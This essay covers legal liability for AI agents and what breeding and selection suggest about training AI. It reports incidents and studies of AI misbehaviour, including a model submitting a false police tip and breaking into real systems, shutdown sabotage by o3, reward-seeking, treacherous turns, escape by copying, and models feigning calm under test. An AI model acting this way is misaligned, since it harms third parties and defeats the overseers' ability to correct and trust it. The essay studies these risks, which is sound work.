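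One argument for strict liability is that it can discourage people from using things that do more harm than good, even when used carefully. Suppose an AI agent earns its owner £200 a year but, despite every reasonable precaution, causes an average of £300 of harm a year to other people. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays nothing because they took reasonable care, so they keep running it. Strict liability would make them pay for the harm, leaving them with an average loss of £100 a year, so they would switch it off.

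Identifying the principal can be difficult. In 2016 a 300-pound security robot ran over a toddler in a Californian shopping centre. Lior would normally hold the shopping centre liable, assuming the centre sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it. The manufacturer would share liability if it knew of the fault and hadn't fixed it.

An employer can often avoid liability if the employee was on what lawyers call a frolic of their own. Lior rejects that defence for AI systems on the ground that they can't pursue an independent course of conduct. That assumption was reasonable in 2020 but is harder to justify now.

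### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and said it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

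Two days later, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions by its models. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company told the agencies involved, said it was changing its training, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

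Responsibility is fairly clear here, because one company, Anthropic, made the model, chose the task and ran the test. If a human tester had sent the police a made-up tip, Anthropic might have argued that the tester was acting outside the job and should be personally liable. Haiku can't be held liable, so that defence would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Lior's rule therefore still makes sense, even if her reason for it is out of date.

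Detection was much harder. The spam filter protected the detectives, but it also hid the false tip from them, and they had no reason to look for it. Whether they learned what had happened depended on Anthropic finding it and choosing to tell them.

A purely self-interested company will report its own mistake only if it expects hiding it to cost more. If reporting costs £1 million in embarrassment and lawyers, and outsiders would discover a hidden mistake 5% of the time, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed £20 million. Heavy penalties for self-reported mistakes would raise that threshold by making reporting more expensive.

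An ordinary lawsuit would also have had little effect, because nobody acted on the tip and there was hardly any harm to compensate. Yet much the same behaviour by the model could have produced a more convincing tip and sent detectives to an innocent person's door. Weil's extra damages, or a fine from a regulator, would make sense for this kind of near miss.

Responsibility is less clear for the four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems. All four took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the mistaken internet connection to a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic. A company whose website was attacked can't know which of them made the mistake, so it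 would be better off if it could recover the full loss from either and let them divide the cost between themselves.

### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a harder case, set in 2030. A home-owner asks an AI agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

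A court would first need what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from each action to a responsible human, but they think this won't be enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, it would be absurd for the law to punish only Wal-Mart, since the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped it. AI agents likewise make many decisions that no human reviews, so Arbel and colleagues think the law should give the agents a reason to behave well.

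Penalizing AI systems requires thick identity, which means sorting AI processes into lasting units that each pursue one set of goals. Otherwise the penalty may fall on the wrong target. For example, Anna might always get the blame when she or her identical twin, Betty, commits a crime. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on. It is hard to know whether copies of an AI model are more like the twins who don't care about each other or the twins who share a goal.

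The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. The owner registers it publicly, and an AI manager receives a secret digital key. The manager can issue other agents limited passes, such as one to inspect network settings or one to spend up to $100. Banks and shops check each pass against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. Whatever an agent does with a valid pass counts as the A-corp's act. A victim can sue the A-corp for its money and use the registry to find the owner.

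Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone looking inside the agents. An AI manager needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it will share control only with agents whose goals it trusts. A copy of Claude trying to book a flight to Istanbul might let a copy that prefers Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but not buy the ticket. A-corps that share control carelessly will waste their money and close.

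The thin half of this proposal is convincing. The technology exists, and it would give Weinstock's collar a legal basis. Arbel and colleagues also accept that voluntary registration won't be enough, since pedestrians can't choose which AI-driven car might hit them. But a rule that every agent must carry identification works only where people can tell that they are dealing with an agent. Police forces often accept anonymous tips, so an AI model could pass for a human witness who is afraid to give a name.

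A-corps could also recreate the judgment-proof problem. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner could put £50,000 into an A-corp and let it risk millions of pounds of other people's money. They reply that judges could make owners of underfunded A-corps pay more, and that legislators could remove the limit if experience showed a need. A minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would address the problem more directly.

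The thick half depends on AI agents responding to penalties. Arbel and colleagues say this is a claim only about behaviour and doesn't attribute fear or ambition to software. An agent that pursues goals will tend to avoid whatever gets in the way of them, whether or not it feels anything, just as bacteria swim away from poisons.

Deterrence does not require consciousness, but an agent must be able to predict the penalty, connect it with what it is about to do, and give it enough weight to change its decision. A bacterium reacts to a chemical it has already met, but the threat of a fine next year could not deter it. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal incentives. This shows that models can take penalties into account, but not that they will do so halfway through a long task that never mentions the law.

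Another objection is that an AI agent might behave well only until it has enough power to gain from behaving badly, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp would help it collect resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could at least see and seize these resources, that an agent with a profitable lawful business has more to lose, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order that benefits them.

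The second reply can be put in numbers. Suppose an agent that revolts has probability *s* of succeeding and gaining *G*, and loses everything if it fails. If its lawful business is worth *W*, it gains by revolting when *sG* > *W*. If *G* is £1 billion, an agent whose business is worth £2 million gains by revolting if its chance of success is above 0.2%. For a business worth £100 million, the threshold is 10%. Wealth therefore makes revolt less tempting, but it may also make revolt more likely to succeed, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

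The third reply assumes that the other A-corps wouldn't revolt at the same time, but they might if most of them ran on copies of a few models. Arbel and colleagues recognize the danger of uniform goals and suggest that voters could require more varied training methods. They also promise to answer the objection about one-off catastrophes, but none of their replies does. Such catastrophes are the hardest case for them, because taking an A-corp's assets can't deter an agent that expects no court to survive.

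### Subtracting the sanction

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, published in January, want software to enforce rules on AI agents while they work. They argue that training leaves a model with something like "you must not", which it may override under pressure, and that an institution adds "or else". If *u*ᵢ(*a*) is what agent *i* gets when the agents act in the way *a*, and *S*ᵢ(*a*) is its sanction, the agent ends up with

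*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *S*ᵢ(*a*).

If the sanction exceeds the most any agent could gain by breaking the rules, no agent benefits from breaking them on its own. Subtracting the sanction from the gain gives the same result whatever the agent's concepts or goals, which makes the scheme attractive for opaque agents.

The rules are set out in a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have and what moves it between them. For example, an agent might go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and regain its standing through good behaviour. One program watches the agents' public actions and messages for violations, another imposes the sanctions, and a permanent log records everything. The simplest chart has only two standings, active and suspended. Pierucci and colleagues warn that it might deter cautious agents from harmless behaviour, while bolder ones might keep breaking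 the rules and accept an occasional suspension.

Their formula leaves out the chance of getting caught, although they say the scheme needs monitoring. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, the sanction has to be more than ten times the gain, as it does for people.

The formula also covers only agents that break the rules alone. One of the main risks the paper discusses is collusion between agents, for instance to keep prices high. A seller may gain almost nothing by raising its price alone, but a lot if its rivals raise theirs too. A sanction based on what one agent could gain alone may therefore be too weak to stop a cartel.

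Pierucci and colleagues claim that their approach gets easier, relative to checking the agents themselves, as the number of agents grows. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together, whereas an institution checks its rules once and then monitors 1,000 agents. But a monitor can hardly recognise a cartel without comparing the agents' behaviour, and Pierucci and colleagues also warn that agents may hide messages in prices or timing.

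A suspension is more reliable than a fine because, like a dog's lead, it works whether or not the agent cares about the penalty. But it works by limiting the agent's power, so it lasts only as long as the agent can't escape it.

### What a sanction needs from an agent

Both proposals work best on an agent that has stable goals, gives weight to penalties and can't avoid them. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child. The execution can't have deterred other pigs, though it may have persuaded owners to keep their animals penned more securely.

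AI agents are better candidates for legal accountability than pigs because they can read the law, but it is doubtful that their goals are stable enough. Arbel and colleagues themselves trace an agent's goals to its training data, two kinds of reward, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the surroundings, and describe these influences as vague and often conflicting. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It did so less often when the instructions said to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. An agent that acts differently after such a small change in wording may react just as unpredictably to the threat of a fine.

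Legal penalties also deter an agent only if it cares about what the court can take, and an agent that values only its current task doesn't. An agent might also escape by copying itself to a computer outside the system. Arbel and colleagues say such a copy is harmless until somebody runs it, like DNA in a test tube. They point out that an A-corp would be a safer customer for anyone selling computing power, which should deter honest sellers from supplying the copy. But they acknowledge that some people prefer to deal with anonymous customers, and a capable agent might steal computing power instead of buying it.

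Even a perfectly obedient agent may not recognise everything a rule covers. Suppose the rule is "do no harm", and the agent recognises as harmful only 60% of the acts that people would call harmful. No penalty, however large, will deter it from the other 40%, because it doesn't expect the penalty to apply to them. Haiku may have treated a murder tip line as one more form to fill in, whereas a human tester would have thought of the detectives and the victim's family.

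The agent could learn more from repeated penalties, but like the CoinRun agent, it might learn the wrong category, such as "things that the monitor catches" instead of "things that harm people".

Recognising possible harm doesn't always stop a model from acting. When Anthropic edited the record of one of the break-ins to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. In some of the original incidents, though, models had tried to stop the task.

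A rule that a program can check, such as "submit no forms on government websites", would have prevented the false tip. But it would also stop an agent from renewing its owner's passport, and somebody has to think of each such rule in advance.

Penalizing the owner avoids most of these difficulties. A developer can be found and made to pay, it has a lasting interest in profit, and its lawyers know what a judge means by harm. Even if it doesn't know how to prevent its model from causing harm, strict liability gives it a reason to use the model less or keep it out of settings where mistakes are expensive.

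### The law in December 2026

No major legal system lets a victim collect damages from an AI model, so claims go to the people and companies responsible for it, much as claims for harm done by a dog go to its owner.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Lior had warned that a defect in an opaque system would be extremely hard to prove. Under the directive, judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The company also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

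The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. A family could claim if a faulty household robot hurt someone, but a police force could not claim for a week wasted on a false tip. Older products stay under the previous rules, and each member state has to write the new rules into its own law.

Americans mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which varies by state. A 2025 California law also requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will evade human control. This requirement governs conduct before a disaster, so liability for harm can't replace it. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly, and a false tip in a spam folder probably wouldn't qualify.

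The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices and has reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry has not established that either company broke the law. It may help most by making incidents more likely to be detected, because the agency can demand records that a company hasn't chosen to publish. But it can't uncover an incident that left no record, or one that nobody has recognised among hundreds of millions of transcripts.

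## Selection over generations

A breeder can make foxes tamer over generations by not breeding from those that bite. This works even on animals that can't foresee a penalty, and the breeder doesn't need to know how a fox sees people or which genes make it calm. The breeder watches what each animal does, breeds from those that behave best, and repeats. Selection can therefore make agents safe to rely on without anyone knowing how they think, provided that the animals differ, their young inherit part of the difference, and the breeder tests for the behaviour people will later depend on.

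### How fast breeding works

The breeder's equation gives the expected progress in one generation:

response = heritability × selection differential, or *R* = *h*²*S*.

The selection differential *S* is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability *h*², between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap their offspring inherit. It is below 1 because some animals are calm thanks to luck or an easy start in life, which they can't pass on.

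Suppose foxes' tameness scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, reports that about 35% of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions to people was genetic, so 0.35 is a reasonable, if slightly generous, figure for heritability. If the breeder keeps the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females, the chosen males average 20.6 points above the mean and the females 14. Cubs get half their genes from each parent, so *S* is the average of the two, 17.3, and

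*R* = 0.35 × 17.3 ≈ 6.

The next generation should average about 56. At the same rate, the tenth would average about 110, a score that only one founder in a billion would reach. In practice, progress slows as breeding uses up the inherited differences, but the calculation illustrates how a breeder can end up with behaviour that no animal in the original population showed.

### Belyaev's foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia to find out whether selection for tameness alone would make them more like dogs. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each cub food by hand and tried to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team graded the foxes, from a bottom class for those that fled or bit to a top class for those that wagged their tails and whined.

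The team chose which foxes to breed by tameness alone. By the 1990s, it bred no more than 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, gives the share as the tamest 10%, which would give almost the same selection differential. Nobody trained the foxes, and most spent their lives in cages with only brief human contact, so that any change would come from breeding rather than experience.

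By the sixth generation, some cubs were so friendly that the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters' hands. The elite made up 18% of cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the population by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes. Trut, who led the work after Belyaev's death, also reports that the few cubs people raised at home were good-tempered pets. This suggests that their tameness carried over from a cage to a house, but the evidence is thin because there were only a few pets and the people who bred them wrote the descriptions.

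The foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. White patches appeared in their coats between the eighth and tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, and later by shorter legs and misaligned jaws. Most of these traits stayed rare, ranging from a few foxes in 100 to a few in 10,000. After 12 generations, the level of stress hormones in the foxes' blood was about half that of unselected foxes, and by the thirtieth generation it had halved again. Belyaev thought that the genes behind tameness also control the timing of an animal's early development, so selecting for tameness changes many other traits.

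That explanation is now in doubt. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes' ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur promoter there holding a tame fox. Some of the Canadian foxes already had white patches or floppy ears, and farmers had bred for unusual coats. In Siberia, white patches were more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones (12% against 1%), but ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were almost equally rare in both (0.23% against 0.17%). Both populations were also small enough for chance to cause large differences, and Lord and colleagues found no data showing that the tamer foxes were the ones with the patches.

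In a reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but object that the critics' criteria exclude traits that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that the data are still insufficient. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accept that domestic animals share such traits but attribute them to changes in how captive animals reproduce. They also mention the reply to Lord that traits foxes already had after decades on farms are hardly evidence against domestication as the cause.

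This dispute is about the foxes' ears and coats. Both sides accept that selection made the foxes tamer, which is what matters for reliance. But the critics' history suggests that the process took longer than Belyaev's ten generations, which built on decades of earlier breeding. A preliminary comparison of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, found that wild and farmed foxes differed more than Belyaev's selected and unselected foxes did. Lord and colleagues add that when Belyaev tried wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up. A breeder can select only among animals that will breed, and only for behaviours that some of them already show.

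Tame animals may also keep more of their wild behaviour than they show. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, domestication typically changes how easily a behaviour is triggered but doesn't remove it. When breeders selected junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people, the birds became calmer but were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. By the same reasoning, a tame fox may still be able to bite like a wild one if frightened enough. A breeder who tests foxes only by handling them gently won't find out how frightened they would have to be.

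### Rejecting unsuitable dogs

Guide dog schools add a second kind of selection by rejecting many of the dogs they breed. Hunt, England and colleagues (2020), in *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire*, followed 261 dogs at the British charity Guide Dogs. Of these, 171 (65.5%) qualified, and the charity withdrew the other 90 because of their behaviour. The 261 don't include 24 dogs withdrawn for health reasons or 33 kept for breeding. Of all the dogs in the British group, 53% became guide dogs.

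Other programmes count differently, which can make them seem stricter. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* (Bray, Otto and colleagues, 2021) estimates that programmes release 50% to 70% of the assistance dogs they train, and as many as 80% of those that come from shelters. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026) counts only 314 of 990 dogs at an Israeli centre as successes, but it treats a dog that went on to help someone with another disability as a failure. These figures show that breeding alone isn't enough, because even a charity that breeds nearly all its own dogs finds many of them unsuitable. They aren't evidence that one school's dogs are safer than another's.

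If a school stopped rejecting dogs and gave all 261 to blind people, about a third of those people would get a dog that the trainers thought unfit. Many of the unfit dogs presumably recognise kerbs and cars as well as their littermates do, but are too easily distracted to be safe. Rejection therefore passes the removal test, and it works without anyone examining the dogs' concepts.

Selection works partly because it is slow. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* (Harvey, Craigon and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of 1,401 British dogs, describes how puppies live with volunteers from the age of two months to 14 months, before formal training begins. A volunteer sees how a puppy reacts to cats, visitors, stairs and dropped food, and a supervisor visits every month or two. Selection continues after the dog starts work. Asher, Harvey and colleagues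 (2017) examined the records of 10,968 dogs in *Application of Survival Analysis and Multistate Modeling to Understand Animal Behavior*. They found that withdrawals for behaviour were most common in the first two years of life, then continued at a steady rate until the dogs were about eight and a half.

Suppose one puppy in five would chase a cat into the road, and a year in a volunteer's home exposes nine in ten of these. Rejecting those puppies reduces the share of cat-chasers from 20% to about 2.4% (0.02/0.82). A fault that appears only in a situation no puppy meets that year will be as common in the qualified dogs as it was in the original puppies.

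Rejecting a dog doesn't improve the next litter unless it also affects which dogs breed. Bray and colleagues point out that a better test finds more of the good dogs in a population but doesn't produce more of them. Breeding does produce more, and the American school Guiding Eyes for the Blind has used it to cut the rate of hip and elbow disease in its dogs by more than 90% in 30 years.

### Bankruptcy and bug fixes

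Selection acts on firms because they copy successful rivals and close when they can't pay their bills. This removes many bad bakeries, because customers can tell when bread is stale, but it is much less effective against dangers customers can't see. An insurer that keeps too little money in reserve might earn more than its careful rivals but have a 2% chance of collapse each year. It would have an 82% chance of surviving ten years (0.98¹⁰). If it did, it would have had ten years of higher profits to spend on growth, and its rivals would have had ten years to notice that caution is less profitable. Bankruptcy removes only insolvent firms, and a firm can stay solvent for a long time while treating customers badly or taking reckless risks.

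When users report a fault in software, a programmer looks for the line that causes it and changes it, as Boeing could do when it connected the second sensor to MCAS. A breeder cannot change one thing about a fox and leave the rest alone. Old, widely used programs are often reliable because programmers have repaired thousands of such faults. But patching, like rejection at a guide dog school, deals only with faults that somebody has noticed.

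A language model has no such line to edit, so developers change its behaviour mainly by training it, which is closer to breeding.

### The Price equation

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. Possible answers are like animals in a population, and an answer becoming more likely is like a fox having many cubs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the resulting change obeys an equation George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

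Pick any trait an answer can have, such as flattering the user. Let *s* be 1 for an answer that flatters and 0 for one that doesn't. If the model gives each answer with probability *P*, the average level of the trait is the sum over all possible questions and answers

*T* = Σ*Ps*.

A training step changes each probability from *P* to *P*′. Let *ω* = *P*′/*P*, so an answer that becomes 20% more likely has an *ω* of 1.2. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of *ω*, weighted by the old probabilities, is also 1:

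Σ*Pω* = Σ*P*′ = 1.

The new level of the trait is

*T*′ = Σ*P*′*s* = Σ*Pωs*.

So the change in the trait is

*T*′ − *T* = Σ*Pωs* − Σ*Ps*.

The first sum is the average of *ω* times *s*. Since the average of *ω* is 1, the second sum equals the average of *ω* multiplied by the average of *s*. The difference between an average product and the product of the averages is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Therefore

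*T*′ − *T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

If 40% of a model's answers flatter the user and a training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely, their share rises to 48%. The covariance gives the same change: 0.4 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.08. Neither calculation uses the reward, so flattery spreads if flattering answers become more likely, even if the grader rewards them for some other quality.

When members of the population can change between rounds, the full equation has a second term, the average of *ω* times the change in *s*. In the fox example, the covariance is the selection differential, 17.3 points. Cubs fail to inherit 65% of that, so the second term is −11.2, and the total is the same 6 points that the breeder's equation gave. For written answers, the second term is zero, because a sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. In the breeder's terms, heritability is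 1, so the full selection differential carries over to the next round.

### Traits that nobody selected

Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiking" to mean the spread of a trait that the reward doesn't target. To test for it, they trained a small language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. In all but one set of runs, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

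The experimenters then gave each model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether its answer changed to match. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, hardly followed any. A model guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a hint that is right half the time is twice as likely to be right as a guess. The models that followed the hints had learned to defer to the user because deferring often led to the right answer during training.

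This trait is a weaker example of hitchhiking than a fox's floppy ears, because following the hint earned rewards. It is closer to the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level. Soubki and colleagues give a purer example, a simulation in which a trait had no effect on the reward but was more common among good answers. The trait still spread, and when they made it more common among bad answers, it declined. They compare hitchhiking to the changes in Belyaev's foxes. The dispute about those changes weakens the comparison, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

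The covariance matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means following every hint. Because the equation is true by definition, this match mainly shows that the experimenters could estimate its terms from samples. Calculating *ω* requires both the old model and the new one. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for past changes and doesn't forecast new ones.

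They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. A developer could do that for hint-following, which is easy to measure, but not for a trait that nobody has thought of.

### Pleasing the grader

A tendency to work out what the grader wants and supply it may earn rewards in every task. Højmark and colleagues looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency, but not how often a released model would act this way, because the run had no safety training.

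*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread in this kind of training and others don't. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training steps equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind gets ten steps of reinforcement, while a habit of pleasing the grader can get all 1,000.

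This complicates the lesson from CoinRun and the detection dogs that more varied training helps. Variety can't remove a shortcut that works in every setting, and doing whatever the grader rewards can be such a shortcut, because every training task has a grader. Some of the detection dogs seem to have found a similar shortcut when they learned to alert to whatever a trainer had prepared. A developer can vary the graders too, but a model may then learn to identify its grader.

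### Selected to be useful

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) takes a more optimistic view, based on what people select AI for. It argues that animals compete for power because their ancestors had to compete for food and mates, and those that didn't care about surviving left no descendants. AI systems have no such history. Technicians keep the electricity on, and a model that loses power simply stops. Developers and customers keep the systems that do what users ask, so AI is selected for usefulness and has no reason to acquire a drive to dominate. Heylighen expects the opposite fault, sycophancy, and cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions.

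This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings ambition. Dogs are an encouraging precedent, since people have long bred them for usefulness and most are friendly. But Heylighen goes further and claims that nothing in the selection or the training would produce a desire for control. Hitchhiking makes that hard to accept, because a trait can spread without anyone selecting for it. An agent that persists when blocked will finish more tasks, and persistence can include getting around the people who set the limits. Anthropic attributed most of its models' unintended actions on real websites to persistence.

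Developers also select models for usefulness as measured by a grader. Heylighen himself describes how people and machines learn to satisfy a measure at the expense of its purpose, as teachers do when they teach to the test. He thinks evolution avoids the worst of this because organisms with badly flawed instincts die. Selection by a grader does not remove a model whose flaws earn it a high score.

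### How far good training carries

A breeder hopes that a fox that is calm in its cage will be calm elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour carried over to new situations in older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when facing fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

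Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. It had presumably learned something specific to that sort of question, just as the detection dogs that practised on pure samples learned those particular smells. Teaching it the reasons for good conduct seems to have given it something it could apply more widely. This is an advantage over foxes, which can't be taught the reasons for not biting.

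Seven months later, Jack Lindsey set out the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier result, which showed only that some training carries over widely. But Lindsey works for the same company, so that result evidently still hadn't solved the problem by then. So a developer can't assume that good behaviour in training will continue elsewhere, and has to check each time.

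### What AI training has in common with breeding

AI training has two of breeding's strengths, many rounds and strong selection. Each run of the arithmetic experiment graded 12,800 answers, and commercial training runs are far larger. By comparison, Belyaev's team took 40 years to breed 45,000 foxes. Unlike breeders, developers can also return to an earlier version when a round goes wrong.

But a grader may score an answer within seconds, whereas trainers judge a puppy after it has spent a year in somebody's home. If bad advice takes six months to do harm, that harm can't lower the answer's score. Developers do learn from incidents after release and train later models differently, but by then millions of people may be using the faulty version. Rejecting the newest model is also harder than rejecting one dog, because the developer may lose the whole cost of training it, while a dog school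 still has the rest of the litter.

Breeding also left the foxes' abilities much as they were, so a thirtieth-generation fox that turned vicious could have done little more damage than one from the first. The training that shapes an AI model's conduct often also makes it more capable, and its developers may then give it longer tasks and more access. People's experience of the last version's behavior may therefore be out of date just when a failure would do more harm.

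The third difference, which may be the most serious, is that a model can recognise a test and may know a lot about how developers train models. A fox doesn't know that the hand in its cage is a test, or that biting it means having no cubs. Suppose 20 foxes in 100 hold still when the experimenter reaches in, but only ten of them are calm and the other ten are pretending until the test is over. The breeder can't tell them apart and breeds from all 20. If cubs behave exactly like their parents, the whole next generation passes the test, and the share of calm foxes rises from 10% to 50%. It stays at 50% however many generations follow, because the calm foxes have no more cubs than the pretenders and the covariance is zero.

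Developers could supply some of what is missing. They could release a model to a few users, wait several months, and train the next version on what went wrong. They could keep its abilities and access fixed while they work on its behavior. They could also score some of its ordinary work, which contains fewer signs of a test. The first two methods take time, and a developer with competitors is reluctant to wait. The third works only while the model can't distinguish the scored work from the rest.
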